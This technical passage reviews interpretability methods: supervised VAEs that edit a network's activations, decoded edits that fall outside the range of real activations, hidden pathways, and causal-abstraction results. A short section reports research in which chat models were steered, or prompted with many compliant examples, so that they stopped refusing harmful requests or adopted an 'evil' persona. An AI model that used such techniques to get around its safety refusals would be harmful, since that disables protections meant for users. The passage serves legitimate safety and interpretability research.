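The gradient ∇m is (2, 0) in both cases. The decoder's derivative with respect to s is (0.8, 1) in A and (0, 1) in B, so by the chain rule the effect per unit of s is 1.6 in A and zero in B. Yet both autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly, and they have identical supervised latents and label accuracy. A residual latent of h₁ − k·h₂ gives an effect of 4k for any k, so the same supervised latent could have any effect, including a negative one.

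A VAE's loss favours A over B, because its KL term favours independent latents. The latents of A are uncorrelated, whereas those of B have a correlation of 0.8. If the residual latent of A is rescaled to a variance of 1, and both autoencoders have the same small reconstruction error, the KL term is lower for A by about 0.26 per input. This difference is fairly small, and A doesn't have the lowest loss. A residual latent with k near 0.62 does slightly better because of the way the encoder's noise passes through the decoder, and its effect would be 2.5. Without a KL term, the loss wouldn't favour A over B.

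Reviews that differ by two units in h₂ differ on average by 1.6 in h₁, and therefore by 3.2 in the output. The edit reproduces that average difference. This shows that the network uses something that varies with h₂, but it doesn't show that the network uses the reviewer's opinion, since a flatly worded review of a meal the reviewer loved would get a low output.

Autoencoder B gives the correct answer about h₂, but its edits can produce unnatural activations. For a typical review with h₁ = h₂ = 1, A decodes an edit of s to −1 as (−0.6, −1), which is an ordinary pair of values. B decodes the same edit as (1, −1), where the gap between the entries is more than three times its standard deviation. This is harmless here because the network ignores h₂, but in a real network such a combination could activate a hidden pathway. A's edit avoids the unusual combination, but it doesn't isolate h₂ because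 it also changes h₁.

An experimenter can separate the two properties by using prompts on which they are less strongly correlated. In a set of reviews where the correlation is only 0.2, reviews two units apart in h₂ would differ on average by 0.8 in the output, but the edit from A would still change the output by 3.2. A mismatch like that suggests the decoder is changing something else along with the labelled property. An experimenter who suspects enthusiasm could label it too and give it its own latent, so that the sentiment edit would hold it constant. This method only controls for correlates that the experimenter has thought to label.

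### When supervision shapes only the encoder

Unlike the two decoders in the example, a trained decoder may not make proper use of s. Tu, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Supervising the Decoder of Variational Autoencoders to Improve Scientific Utility*, trace this to the loss. The label term depends only on the latents and the classifier applied to them, so its derivative with respect to the decoder's parameters is zero. At the end of training, the label term's gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters cancels the combined gradient of the reconstruction and KL terms. Given that encoder, the decoder satisfies the same conditions as it would in a VAE with no labels, and labels influence it only through the latents it receives.

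An unsupervised VAE trains its encoder to find the latents that best explain an input, given the decoder. The label term in a supervised VAE's loss pulls the encoder away from those latents. If the pull is strong, the latents may carry label information that the decoder hardly uses.

Tu and colleagues tested for this by freezing the decoder and the classifier after training and fitting a new encoder without the label term. If the decoder builds label-related features from the latents that the classifier reads, the new encoder has to recover those latents to reconstruct the data, and the classifier should still work. They tried this on images of handwritten digits and on electrical recordings from the brains of 26 mice, where the labels were three levels of stress. All the VAEs in this table used neural network decoders.

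| Label accuracy | Digits | Mouse recordings |
|---|---|---|
| VAE trained without labels, classifier added later | 89.33% | 58.27% |
| Supervised VAE | 97.66% | 88.80% |
| Supervised VAE with a refitted encoder | 15.97% | 35.70% |
| VAE with a supervised decoder | 93.08% | 73.80% |

Refitting reduced accuracy almost to chance, which is 10% for ten digits and about 33% for three stress levels. The reconstructed digits looked reasonable before and after refitting, so neither label accuracy nor reconstruction quality would have revealed the problem.

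The last row shows their remedy. The decoder and encoder first take a training step on the reconstruction and KL terms alone. The algorithm then measures the label loss using the updated encoder and adjusts the decoder so that an encoder fitted to it will predict the labels better. This lowers accuracy somewhat and requires a flexible decoder. With a much simpler decoder, which builds each digit by adding non-negative parts, accuracy was 65.24%, no better than the 65.66% of a refitted supervised VAE.

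The digit experiment is an extreme case because it gave the label term a weight of 10,000. *LatentGuard* weights that term at a fifth of the reconstruction term, although the two models scale their losses differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable. Tu and colleagues didn't decode into a second network, but their refitting test applies directly to a network's activations and needs only one more round of training. If the refitted supervised latent no longer predicts its label, there is little reason to expect that changing it will produce the activation of an input with a different label.

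### Label information in the residual latents

A decoder also doesn't need the supervised latent if it can get the same information from other latents. Joy and colleagues warn that a VAE with a latent set directly to the label may capture what it needs for reconstruction in the residual latents, which have more capacity. *LatentGuard* has almost forty residual latents for every supervised one, which gives them ample capacity to do this. In the extreme case, the residual latents contain the whole activation, the decoder reconstructs it from them alone, and ∂D/∂s is zero while label accuracy stays perfect.

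Joy and colleagues measured how much the label latents control the decoded image by swapping them between photographs of faces. They combined the label latents of one face with the residual latents of another, decoded the result, and used a separately trained classifier to detect the labelled characteristics. If the label latents control those characteristics, the classifier's probabilities for the new image should be close to those for the face that supplied the label latents. With every training image labelled, the four VAEs they compared had similar label accuracies, from 0.864 to 0.900. But the average difference in the classifier's log-probabilities ranged from 0.758 to 2.121, and in the VAE with the largest difference, the label latents had almost no effect on the decoded image.

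The two measures ranked the VAEs in different orders. M2 predicted labels better than DIVA (0.893 against 0.877) but did worse on the swap (1.143 against 0.941). To run the same check on activations, an experimenter can decode the sentiment latent of a positive review together with the residual latents of a negative one, then read the result with an independent probe before passing it to the rest of the network.

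The training loss can also penalise leakage. In Ding, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning*, training maximises the usual VAE objective plus, for each label y,

(best log-likelihood of y from its own latent) − (best log-likelihood of y from all the other latents).

The subtracted term trains the encoder against a classifier, as Klys and colleagues did earlier. This penalty can only remove information that its classifier can detect, so a more powerful decoder may still recover some of what remains.

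In the two-entry example, this penalty would favour autoencoder A, in which editing s also changes h₁, over autoencoder B. If the entries are normally distributed and a review counts as positive when h₂ is above zero, a classifier can predict the label with about 80% accuracy from B's residual latent, h₁, but only at chance from A's. The penalty prevents the decoder from ignoring the supervised latent by routing everything correlated with the label through it. Editing that latent is then more likely to have an effect, but the effect is no more informative about which of the correlated properties the network uses.

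Such a penalty also causes a problem when labels are related, because "all the other latents" includes the latents for other labels. In *LatentGuard*, for example, accurate latents for prompt categories such as violence would largely indicate whether a prompt is benign, so the penalty would work against the label term. Applying the penalty only to the residual latents would avoid this conflict.

### What success with a nonlinear decoder shows

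A very flexible map raises the opposite worry, that an edit might produce the predicted output in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind about causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Its usual test closely resembles a decoded edit. An invertible function, the alignment map, turns an activation into latents. The experimenter copies in one latent from a run on another input, inverts the map, and lets the network continue. The map passes the test if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same change to one of its variables.

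Sutter and colleagues show that if any invertible function is allowed, some map passes perfectly for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs.
- Each input produces a distinct activation at every layer.
- Every possible output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has room for the variables of the algorithm, in the right order.

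Under these conditions, the map can act much like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activation and sending the edited latents to whichever activation produces the required answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as maps for the Pythia language models, using the task of finishing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to". On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached 100% accuracy on test examples. Maps for a small randomly initialised network reached more than 80% on a different task.

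This objection applies less directly to a supervised VAE. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on the network's outputs after each edit, so the training rewarded any map that led to the right answer. A supervised VAE trained only to rebuild activations and predict labels never receives those outputs, so its training cannot search for activations that make the model write "great". The objection applies fully if the training does include edited outputs, and partly if the experimenter tries many latents, layers and strengths and keeps the combination that works.

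Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute what it implies. They compare it to the arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, far too many physical systems count as running a given program. In their view, a network matched by an unrestricted map does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, and the map can be used to control the network. But they think the map may not provide an explanation, which should also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training.

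By that standard, a successful edit with a nonlinear decoder shows that the decoded activation controls the output. To support a claim about what the network ordinarily uses, the edit also has to work on inputs unlike those used to fit the VAE. An ordinary held-out set is not enough, because the maps for random networks worked on one. But the learned map failed when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. A comparable test for sentiment would be to fit the VAE on restaurant reviews and then edit the same latent on hotel or film reviews.

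The other common reply is to limit the map, usually to linear functions. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it doesn't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that had been shown to be stored this way. For a supervised VAE, a reasonable compromise is to train a second version with a linear decoder. If only the nonlinear version has the predicted effect, the result needs more support from tests on new kinds of input.

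Using a linear map doesn't fully prevent this problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", with one neuron added. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose a latent reads a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction the model uses for singular and plural, and its value is copied from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The neuron's values differ by 2, and if nothing else differs, the edit raises both the neuron and the plural direction by 1. The model moves towards "are", as if it used gender to choose the verb. The paper also finds cases of this kind in trained models, using linear maps on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

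The latent in that example reads from one direction and writes to another. A supervised VAE can do the same because its label term constrains only the encoder. Training an identical VAE on the activations of a network with random weights would show how large an effect the autoencoder can produce by itself.

Geiger and colleagues' account of representation suggests a check that doesn't use the decoder. They require that a representation carry information the system uses and that it can be wrong, so its errors should help explain the system's errors. An experimenter can collect real reviews that the sentiment latent scores incorrectly, such as sarcastic ones it scores as positive, and see whether the model's own completions go wrong in the same direction. A flexible decoder can't produce that agreement, but another feature that makes the same errors on sarcastic reviews could.

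## Decoded activations that the network never produces

Any test that uses the decoder can also give the network activations that it never produces on real inputs. The decoder returns a vector for any setting of the latents, including settings that no real input encodes to, and the remaining layers turn any vector into an output. Those layers were trained only on real activations. Their response to other vectors may be sensible, but it may also depend on weights that have no effect on real inputs. Proofs and very small networks show how this can happen, but not how often it happens in a large model.

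### How a VAE decoder leaves the real distribution

An edit can move the latents into a prior hole, a region that the encoder almost never uses. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) shows that the loss doesn't constrain the decoder there at all. The decoder's output in a hole depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Setting a latent to an extreme value is the most obvious way to land in a hole. *Smoothing Dark Areas in Molecular Latent Diffusion* (2026) maps the latents of 2,000 molecules and finds that the ones that decode to chemically invalid structures lie mostly in the sparse outer regions. Adding random noise to the latents, at up to half their normal spread, left 90.5% of decoded molecules valid in one VAE, 44.4% in another and 32.6% in a third. Software can check whether a molecule is valid, but there is no such check for an activation.

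An edit can land in a hole even if each latent stays near the middle of its usual range. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) decoded latents that are plausible under the standard normal but that the encoder rarely produces. These latents were scattered throughout the latent space and gave visibly bad images. On two image datasets, the VAE's own likelihood estimate was higher for these images than for real ones, so an experimenter can't rely on that estimate to screen decoded activations.

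The number of holes depends on how the VAE was trained. *dpVAEs* (2019) finds them in β-VAEs, which usually give the KL term extra weight. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) finds none in plain VAEs for text, but does find them when existing remedies for posterior collapse are applied. *LatentGuard* gradually increases the KL weight, which is also meant to prevent posterior collapse, so its latent space is worth checking for holes.

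A decoder can also produce an unreal activation by averaging real ones. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, works out the simplest case exactly. Suppose every positive review has the activation a and every negative review has −a. The encoder gives the sentiment latent a mean of m for positive reviews and −m for negative ones, with standard deviation s. The decoder that minimises squared error then returns the average of a and −a, weighted by how likely each kind of review is to have produced the latent value z:

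D(z) = a · tanh(z/ℓ), where ℓ = s²/m.

With m = 0.95 and s = 0.3, ℓ is about 0.095. A latent of 0.2 decodes to 0.97a, 0.1 to 0.78a, and 0 to the zero vector. In a traversal from −0.95 to 0.95, nearly all the change in the activation happens near the middle. Kalinin calls this transition a wall and counts a point as inside it if neither class has a probability above 90%. Here the wall takes up about 11% of the traversal, and he estimates 5–15% for a wide range of settings.

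If the model's output jumps suddenly during a traversal, the decoder may therefore have caused the jump, even if the network responds smoothly to its activations. The values inside the wall may also be unrealistic. Lukewarm reviews might have activations near the zero vector, but there may be no real prompt halfway between an attack prompt and a harmless one. Kalinin makes the same point about images, where some blends resemble actual intermediate states and others are meaningless averages.

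An edit can easily miss the region of latent space that belongs to a rare label. In one of Kalinin's calculations, a class that makes up 5% of the data gets only 0.2% of the standard normal's probability. An attack strategy with few training examples could occupy a similarly small region, and setting its latent to a round number such as 2 might overshoot it.

The encoder and decoder can also assign different meanings to the same latent value. In *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, Hayashi (2026) categorizes each latent setting both by a rule fitted to the encoder and by what the decoder produces from it. He constructs two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly and have identical losses on every example, yet the two categories always match in one VAE and never match in the other. In VAEs trained on handwritten digits, agreement was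 0.770 for latents encoded from real images and 0.525 for latents drawn from the standard normal. Edited latents belong to neither group, but the drop suggests that a label that is reliable on real data may be less reliable after an edit. Re-encoding the decoded output can reveal some of these mismatches.

### Combinations that never occur together

Each latent can have an ordinary value while the combination is one that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates between real activations almost always risks this. Suppose the real activations of a class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Keeping the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

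√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41r.

The exchanged point is well outside the disc, although both of its coordinates came from real activations. This is the worst case, and if the two original points are chosen uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of exchanges land outside it.

Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every exchange of coordinates between its points. Exchanging coordinates one at a time can produce any combination of values that occur individually, so the shape must contain all those combinations, and a convex shape that contains them all is a box.

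Replacing one review's sentiment latent with the value from another review, while keeping the other latents fixed, can create a new combination of latent values. If the latents were fully independent, this combination would be as typical as any other. The KL term favours independence, but related labels tend to make the latents correlated. In *LatentGuard*, for example, prompts with high values on both the "violence" and "benign" latents should be rare, but raising one latent without lowering the other could easily produce this combination.

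Some decoders can handle new combinations of latent values. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies decoders that process each group of latents separately and add the results. The researchers trained one on images of two balls at different heights, leaving out every image in which both balls were in the upper half. This decoder and an ordinary one both reconstructed the training images accurately, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half.

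The guarantee behind this result holds only if the real data is also a sum of separate parts and those parts are sufficiently nonlinear, which rules out a purely linear decoder. Lachapelle and colleagues also stress that separating the latents correctly doesn't guarantee the result if the decoder can take any form. An additive decoder can't draw one ball partly hidden behind another, because what is visible depends on both balls' positions. Sentiment and sarcasm may interact similarly in a language model's activations. Even when the conditions hold, the decoder may accurately produce a combination that never occurs in reality.

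### A circuit with a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues demonstrate a hidden pathway with a circuit that has four activation entries and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, called case 1 and case 2.

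The edit adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

A difference edit with a linear VAE decoder also adds a fixed vector, so a supervised latent could make exactly this change.

| Activation | Entries | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
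| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited class B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited class B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit switches both class-B activations to class A, so it succeeds in both cases if judged by output alone. But in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation of either class. Unit 3 is a hidden pathway, and we learn nothing from its response about how the circuit normally recognises class A. In case 2 the score comes from unit 1, which class A also uses, although the edited activation is still not natural.

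Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations. When they do this, the switch to class A disappears, which they take as confirmation that the unrealistic part of the activation caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check also removes the effect in case 2, where there was no hidden pathway. In both cases the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A activations, which scores 0.

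By the same arithmetic, an averaging decoder could hide a real effect. If a VAE's latents don't distinguish the two kinds of class-A activation, its decoder will return their average. The circuit classifies both originals as class A but not the average, so the edit would appear to have failed.

Recording which units are active separates the two cases, and Grant and colleagues also recommend it. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their units are rarely exactly zero. An experimenter would instead have to look for units whose values fall outside their range on real inputs.

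A hidden pathway doesn't need a dedicated unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ equals h₂ on every real input, so the two always cancel. Take the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1. A latent that read h₂ would distinguish these two inputs perfectly, and editing it would change the output as predicted. Yet on real inputs the output depends only on h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

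### Harmless departures and delayed effects

Many unrealistic activations do no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result the same, since

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

The changes to an activation that leave every unit the same form the null space of W. In the three-unit circuit, (2, 0, 5, −3) is one of them. Adding it to any activation changes none of the units but moves the activation a distance of about 6.2, far from all the natural ones.

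Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to all the remaining layers. They count a change as behaviourally null if it leaves the final output the same for every activation in a chosen set. They give the example of a network that uses only the sign of some quantity. Suppose that quantity is usually 3 in long positive reviews and 1 in short ones. Setting it to 1 for a long review creates a combination that may never occur, but the output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

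Whether a departure from the network's usual activations matters depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. A behaviourally null change, which leaves the network's output the same, doesn't undermine a conclusion about that output, but it could mislead someone studying an intermediate layer, where the change may still be visible. An experimenter may also make such a change deliberately, since pushing an activation along a direction is one way to show that the network ignores that direction.

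Some changes look harmless only because the experimenter tested too few prompts. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a final layer to their circuit, with three possible classes and a number v that represents the context:

- class A scores unit 1 + unit 2 + ½ · unit 3
- class B scores 0.25
- class C scores unit 3 + v − 1.

In the edited case 1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. Class A scores 0.25, which ties with class B, and the circuit's rule breaks the tie in favour of A. Class C scores v − 0.5. The edit has the predicted effect if v is below 0.75, but above that the circuit chooses class C. With any of the natural activations, class C could win only if v exceeded 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would not see the problem.

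In the restaurant example, an edit that makes reviews more positive might also make the model refuse an unrelated request later in the conversation. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activations differ from real ones and trying the edit in several contexts.

### Keeping edits close to real activations

The same paper tests a way to reduce these departures. For each edit, Grant and colleagues average real activations that have the values the edit is meant to produce. A new loss term penalises the distance and the angle between the edited activation and this average. They apply this loss to the linear alignment maps used in tests of causal abstraction.

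Their main test used a small artificial network whose inputs belonged to ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, with 16 further entries of pure noise. They measured how far the edited activations were from the real ones with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. The distance was 0.032 for maps trained only to produce the right output and 0.007 for maps trained only with the new loss. Interchange accuracy, the share of edits that gave the predicted class, was 0.997 and 0.9988 respectively, so the more realistic edits worked at least as well.

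They also transferred better. Grant and colleagues fitted maps on one group of four classes and tested them on another group of four. Across 30 training runs, greater distance from the real activations was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes, and accounted for 73% of the variation. But the slope was only −0.34, so an increase in distance from 0.007 to 0.032 corresponds to a drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point. The runs also used different training losses, so something other than distance may have caused part of the relationship.

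Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. In their circuit, for example, the input to unit 3 is exactly zero for the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0), so lowering the last entry by 0.01 switches the unit on. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to the same activation leaves the unit off, even though the change is more than 600 times as large.

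An experimenter could train a supervised VAE in a similar way, by decoding edited latents during training and comparing them with the average of real activations that have the requested label. But that average may be unrealistic. In the three-unit circuit, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit doesn't classify as A. Comparing each edit with the nearest few real activations would avoid some of this averaging. Grant and colleagues have also reduced the distance between edited and real activations in a language model, where it is much harder to tell whether hidden pathways remain.

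### Whether any prompt could produce the edited activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that if you steer a language model by adding a vector v to its activations at every token, then with probability 1 the result matches no activation that the model would compute from any prompt.

The proof asks what an exact match would require. Let F(s) be the activation the model computes for a prompt s just before v is added, and let F(s′) be the unsteered activation for some other prompt s′. Both depend on the model's parameters. A match means that

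g = ‖F(s′) − F(s) − v‖² = 0.

If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, then g is a real-analytic function of the parameters and v, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. So for any particular pair of prompts, randomly drawn parameters and a randomly drawn vector have zero probability of producing a match. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the total probability of a match across all of them is also zero.

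Steering vectors aren't usually random, so Mishra and colleagues prove the same for vectors computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. They also show that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token. To extend the results from random parameters to trained models, they rely on earlier work showing that ordinary training doesn't make different prompts share an activation.

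The theorem does not exactly describe decoded edits, because a nonlinear decoder adds a different vector for each prompt and a replacement edit discards the original activation. A decoded edit is still just as unlikely to exactly match an activation the network produces, since those activations are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, but actual models round them, so matches are possible in principle.

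The bigger limitation is that an exact match is too strict a standard. The unedited reconstruction D(E(h)) would almost surely fail it too, and so would a real activation with a little random noise added, even if neither changed the output. The theorem therefore applies equally to the harmless change (2, 0, 5, −3) and to one that activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues use a more practical standard, which treats real activations as filling whole regions, so an edit can stay inside one.

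The important property of a decoded edit is its closeness to real activations in the directions that affect the output. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness as an open question, though their experiments give some indication. They steered three chat models, with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona. A search algorithm then tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that would reproduce the recorded activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but for steered ones it found no match even at the first token.

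The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the models responded normally to that prompt without steering. Steering had therefore moved the activations away from the original prompt without bringing them close to another prompt of the same length. Distance alone doesn't show whether the move was harmful, because it includes changes in directions that the later layers ignore.

Prompts can also produce behaviour similar to that of a steered model through different activations. Mishra and colleagues showed a Llama model up to 64 examples of harmful requests followed by compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the model refused less often, much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. So even if no prompt can reproduce a decoded activation, a prompt may still produce the same kind of output.

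## Experiments on image classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups edited the internal representations of image classifiers through an autoencoder or a similar network. None combined a VAE, human labels and insertion of the edits into the classifier's activations in one experiment, but each used some of these.

### Autoencoders inserted into a classifier (2018)

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) aimed to explain a classifier's decisions in terms of things people recognise, such as a head or a person's outline. They inserted autoencoders at several depths of three networks: VGG19, trained on photographs of birds, and VGG16 and a small six-layer network, both trained to detect pedestrians. Each latent was a whole coded image showing where in the photograph some feature appeared. The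 autoencoders used no concept labels and weren't VAEs, which the paper mentions as future work.

The training loss had two reconstruction terms. With F(h) as the class probabilities that the remaining layers compute from h, they are

shallow loss = ‖D(E(h)) − h‖₁

deep loss = KL(F(h) ‖ F(D(E(h)))).

The shallow loss is the sum of the absolute errors in the activation (the L1 norm), and the deep loss measures how far the autoencoder changes the classifier's output. Harradon and colleagues weighted the deep loss much more heavily, because an autoencoder that doesn't have to copy activations exactly has more freedom to find interpretable features. The deep loss also trains the decoder to focus on the parts of the activation that affect later layers. Further loss terms made the coded images sparse and smooth so that people could interpret them.

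The drawback is that a decoder can match the output with an activation that produces it in a different way. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit circuit, a decoder could return (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) in place of the natural activation (0, 1, 1, 0). Both score 0.5, but the decoded one gets there through the hidden pathway. The deep loss would be zero, and only the lightly weighted shallow loss would be nonzero, at 1.5. Harradon and colleagues also trained each deeper autoencoder with the shallower ones already in place, so it learned from activations that earlier decoders had altered. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) goes further and drops the activation term, training a sparse autoencoder only to be sparse and to match the model's output.

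To measure effects, Harradon and colleagues ran many images through the network and set each coded image to zero with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. They averaged each coded image to a single number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a causal model in which the features at each depth depend only on those at the depth before. From this model they computed an expected causal effect. For a feature X and an output y,

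effect of x = P(y | do(X = x)) − P(y)

expected effect = Σ P(X = x | evidence) · (effect of x),

where do(X = x) means that the experimenter sets the feature to x, and the sum runs over its possible values. P(y) uses only evidence that X can't influence, but the weights in the sum use all the evidence, including the classifier's answer.

This measure can be much smaller than the change an edit causes. Suppose a feature is active in 30% of images, and the classifier answers "pedestrian" with probability 0.8 if we switch the feature on and 0.5 if we switch it off. Without an edit the probability is 0.59, so switching the feature on raises it by 0.21 and switching it off lowers it by 0.09. The expected effect weights these two changes by the probabilities that the feature was active and inactive. If we know that the classifier answered "pedestrian", the feature was active with probability 0.41,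 and the expected effect is about 0.03, a tenth of the difference between on and off. If we don't know the answer, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the two changes cancel exactly.

In VGG16, a feature that seemed to trace a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 across the pedestrian dataset. On one photograph, its effect was 0.13, the largest of any feature for that image. A feature for feet from the same autoencoder had an expected effect of 0.0007. This suggests that the classifier relies more on outlines than on feet, although the gap may partly reflect how often each feature is active.

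Comparisons between depths are harder to interpret. The largest expected effect at each depth rises steadily from 0.017 in the shallowest autoencoder to 0.175 in the deepest, but some of the influence of early features may be lost in the fitted model, where they can affect the output only through later features that have been reduced to two bins.

### Whether decoding preserves natural correlations

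Harradon and colleagues pointed out that editing neurons directly could produce activations that no input would cause. They expected editing the autoencoder's code to avoid this because the autoencoder would have captured the correlations between neurons, so the decoded activations should "retain their statistics". They do not report measuring whether this happened.

The expectation is reasonable for codes that resemble those of real images, but zeroing a feature can create a combination that never occurred in training, such as a strong outline with no head. The sparsity term helps a little, because zero is a common value for each individual feature. Fourteen features remained active in the pedestrian network. With each zeroed one time in ten, about 41% of runs would have removed at least two of them.

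The heavy weight on the deep loss is another reason to doubt the expectation. It is meant to let the decoder alter activations, so even an unedited reconstruction may not have natural statistics.

In *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) reused the losses, the zeroing and the effect measure, again without a VAE or concept labels. They zeroed a feature of a VGG19 bird classifier that the earlier work had singled out, found an expected effect of 0.0076, and took this as validation. In a network that diagnoses chest X-rays, five features had effects between 0.0028 and 0.0138. When the researchers masked a random 10% of each image, the largest effect fell to about −0.00001. They suggest this sensitivity could help detect tampered images. It also makes the original effects hard to treat as stable properties of the classifier, especially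 since the researchers didn't test random edits to show how large an effect could arise by chance.

### Invertible networks (2020)

In 2020 a group in Heidelberg found a way to remove reconstruction error entirely. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, replaced the autoencoder with an invertible network, which turns an activation into an equal number of latents and can be run exactly backwards. It consists of simple steps. One of them splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

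a′ = a · s(b) + t(b),

where s and t are ordinary neural networks. Since b passes through unchanged, anyone who has a′ and b can recompute s(b) and t(b) and recover a = (a′ − t(b))/s(b). The next step changes b in the same way, using a′.

This method uses human supervision, though it isn't a VAE. It groups the latents into factors, one for each chosen concept and a residual factor for everything else. Instead of labelling each image, the researchers supply pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. Training pushes every factor towards a standard normal distribution, makes the shared factor strongly correlated across the pair (0.9), and makes the other factors uncorrelated. For a concept with no ready examples, a user can draw two sketches, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer program redraws the training images in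 both styles.

When inversion is exact, the reconstruction error r is zero, so replacement edits and difference edits are identical. The unedited reconstruction equals the original activation, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

Even with exact inversion, an edited activation can be unrealistic, because the network returns an activation for any combination of factors, including combinations that no image produces. Esser and colleagues found an example of this in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their plot of its latents has an empty corner where women with beards would be. When they moved the codes of four faces in a "more beard" direction, three of the faces also changed apparent gender. Holding gender fixed would have moved any female face into the empty corner. Choosing between these two kinds of edit is the same as choosing between autoencoders A and B in the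 two-entry example, and exact reconstruction doesn't help with that choice.

Esser and colleagues tested the effect of their factors on two classifiers. The first recognised coloured handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy. They took its 64-entry activation just before the final classification layer and split it into 22 latents for the digit, 11 for the colour and 31 for the rest. Then they moved one factor at a time along a random walk that stayed near its original value, mapped each point back to an activation, and ran the final layer on it. The predicted class changed with the digit factor but hardly at all with the colour factor.

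The second classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of animal. Its predictions often changed when the researchers altered the roundness of contours but not when they altered the greyscale factor. They plot the class probabilities in both cases but do not report how often the predictions changed.

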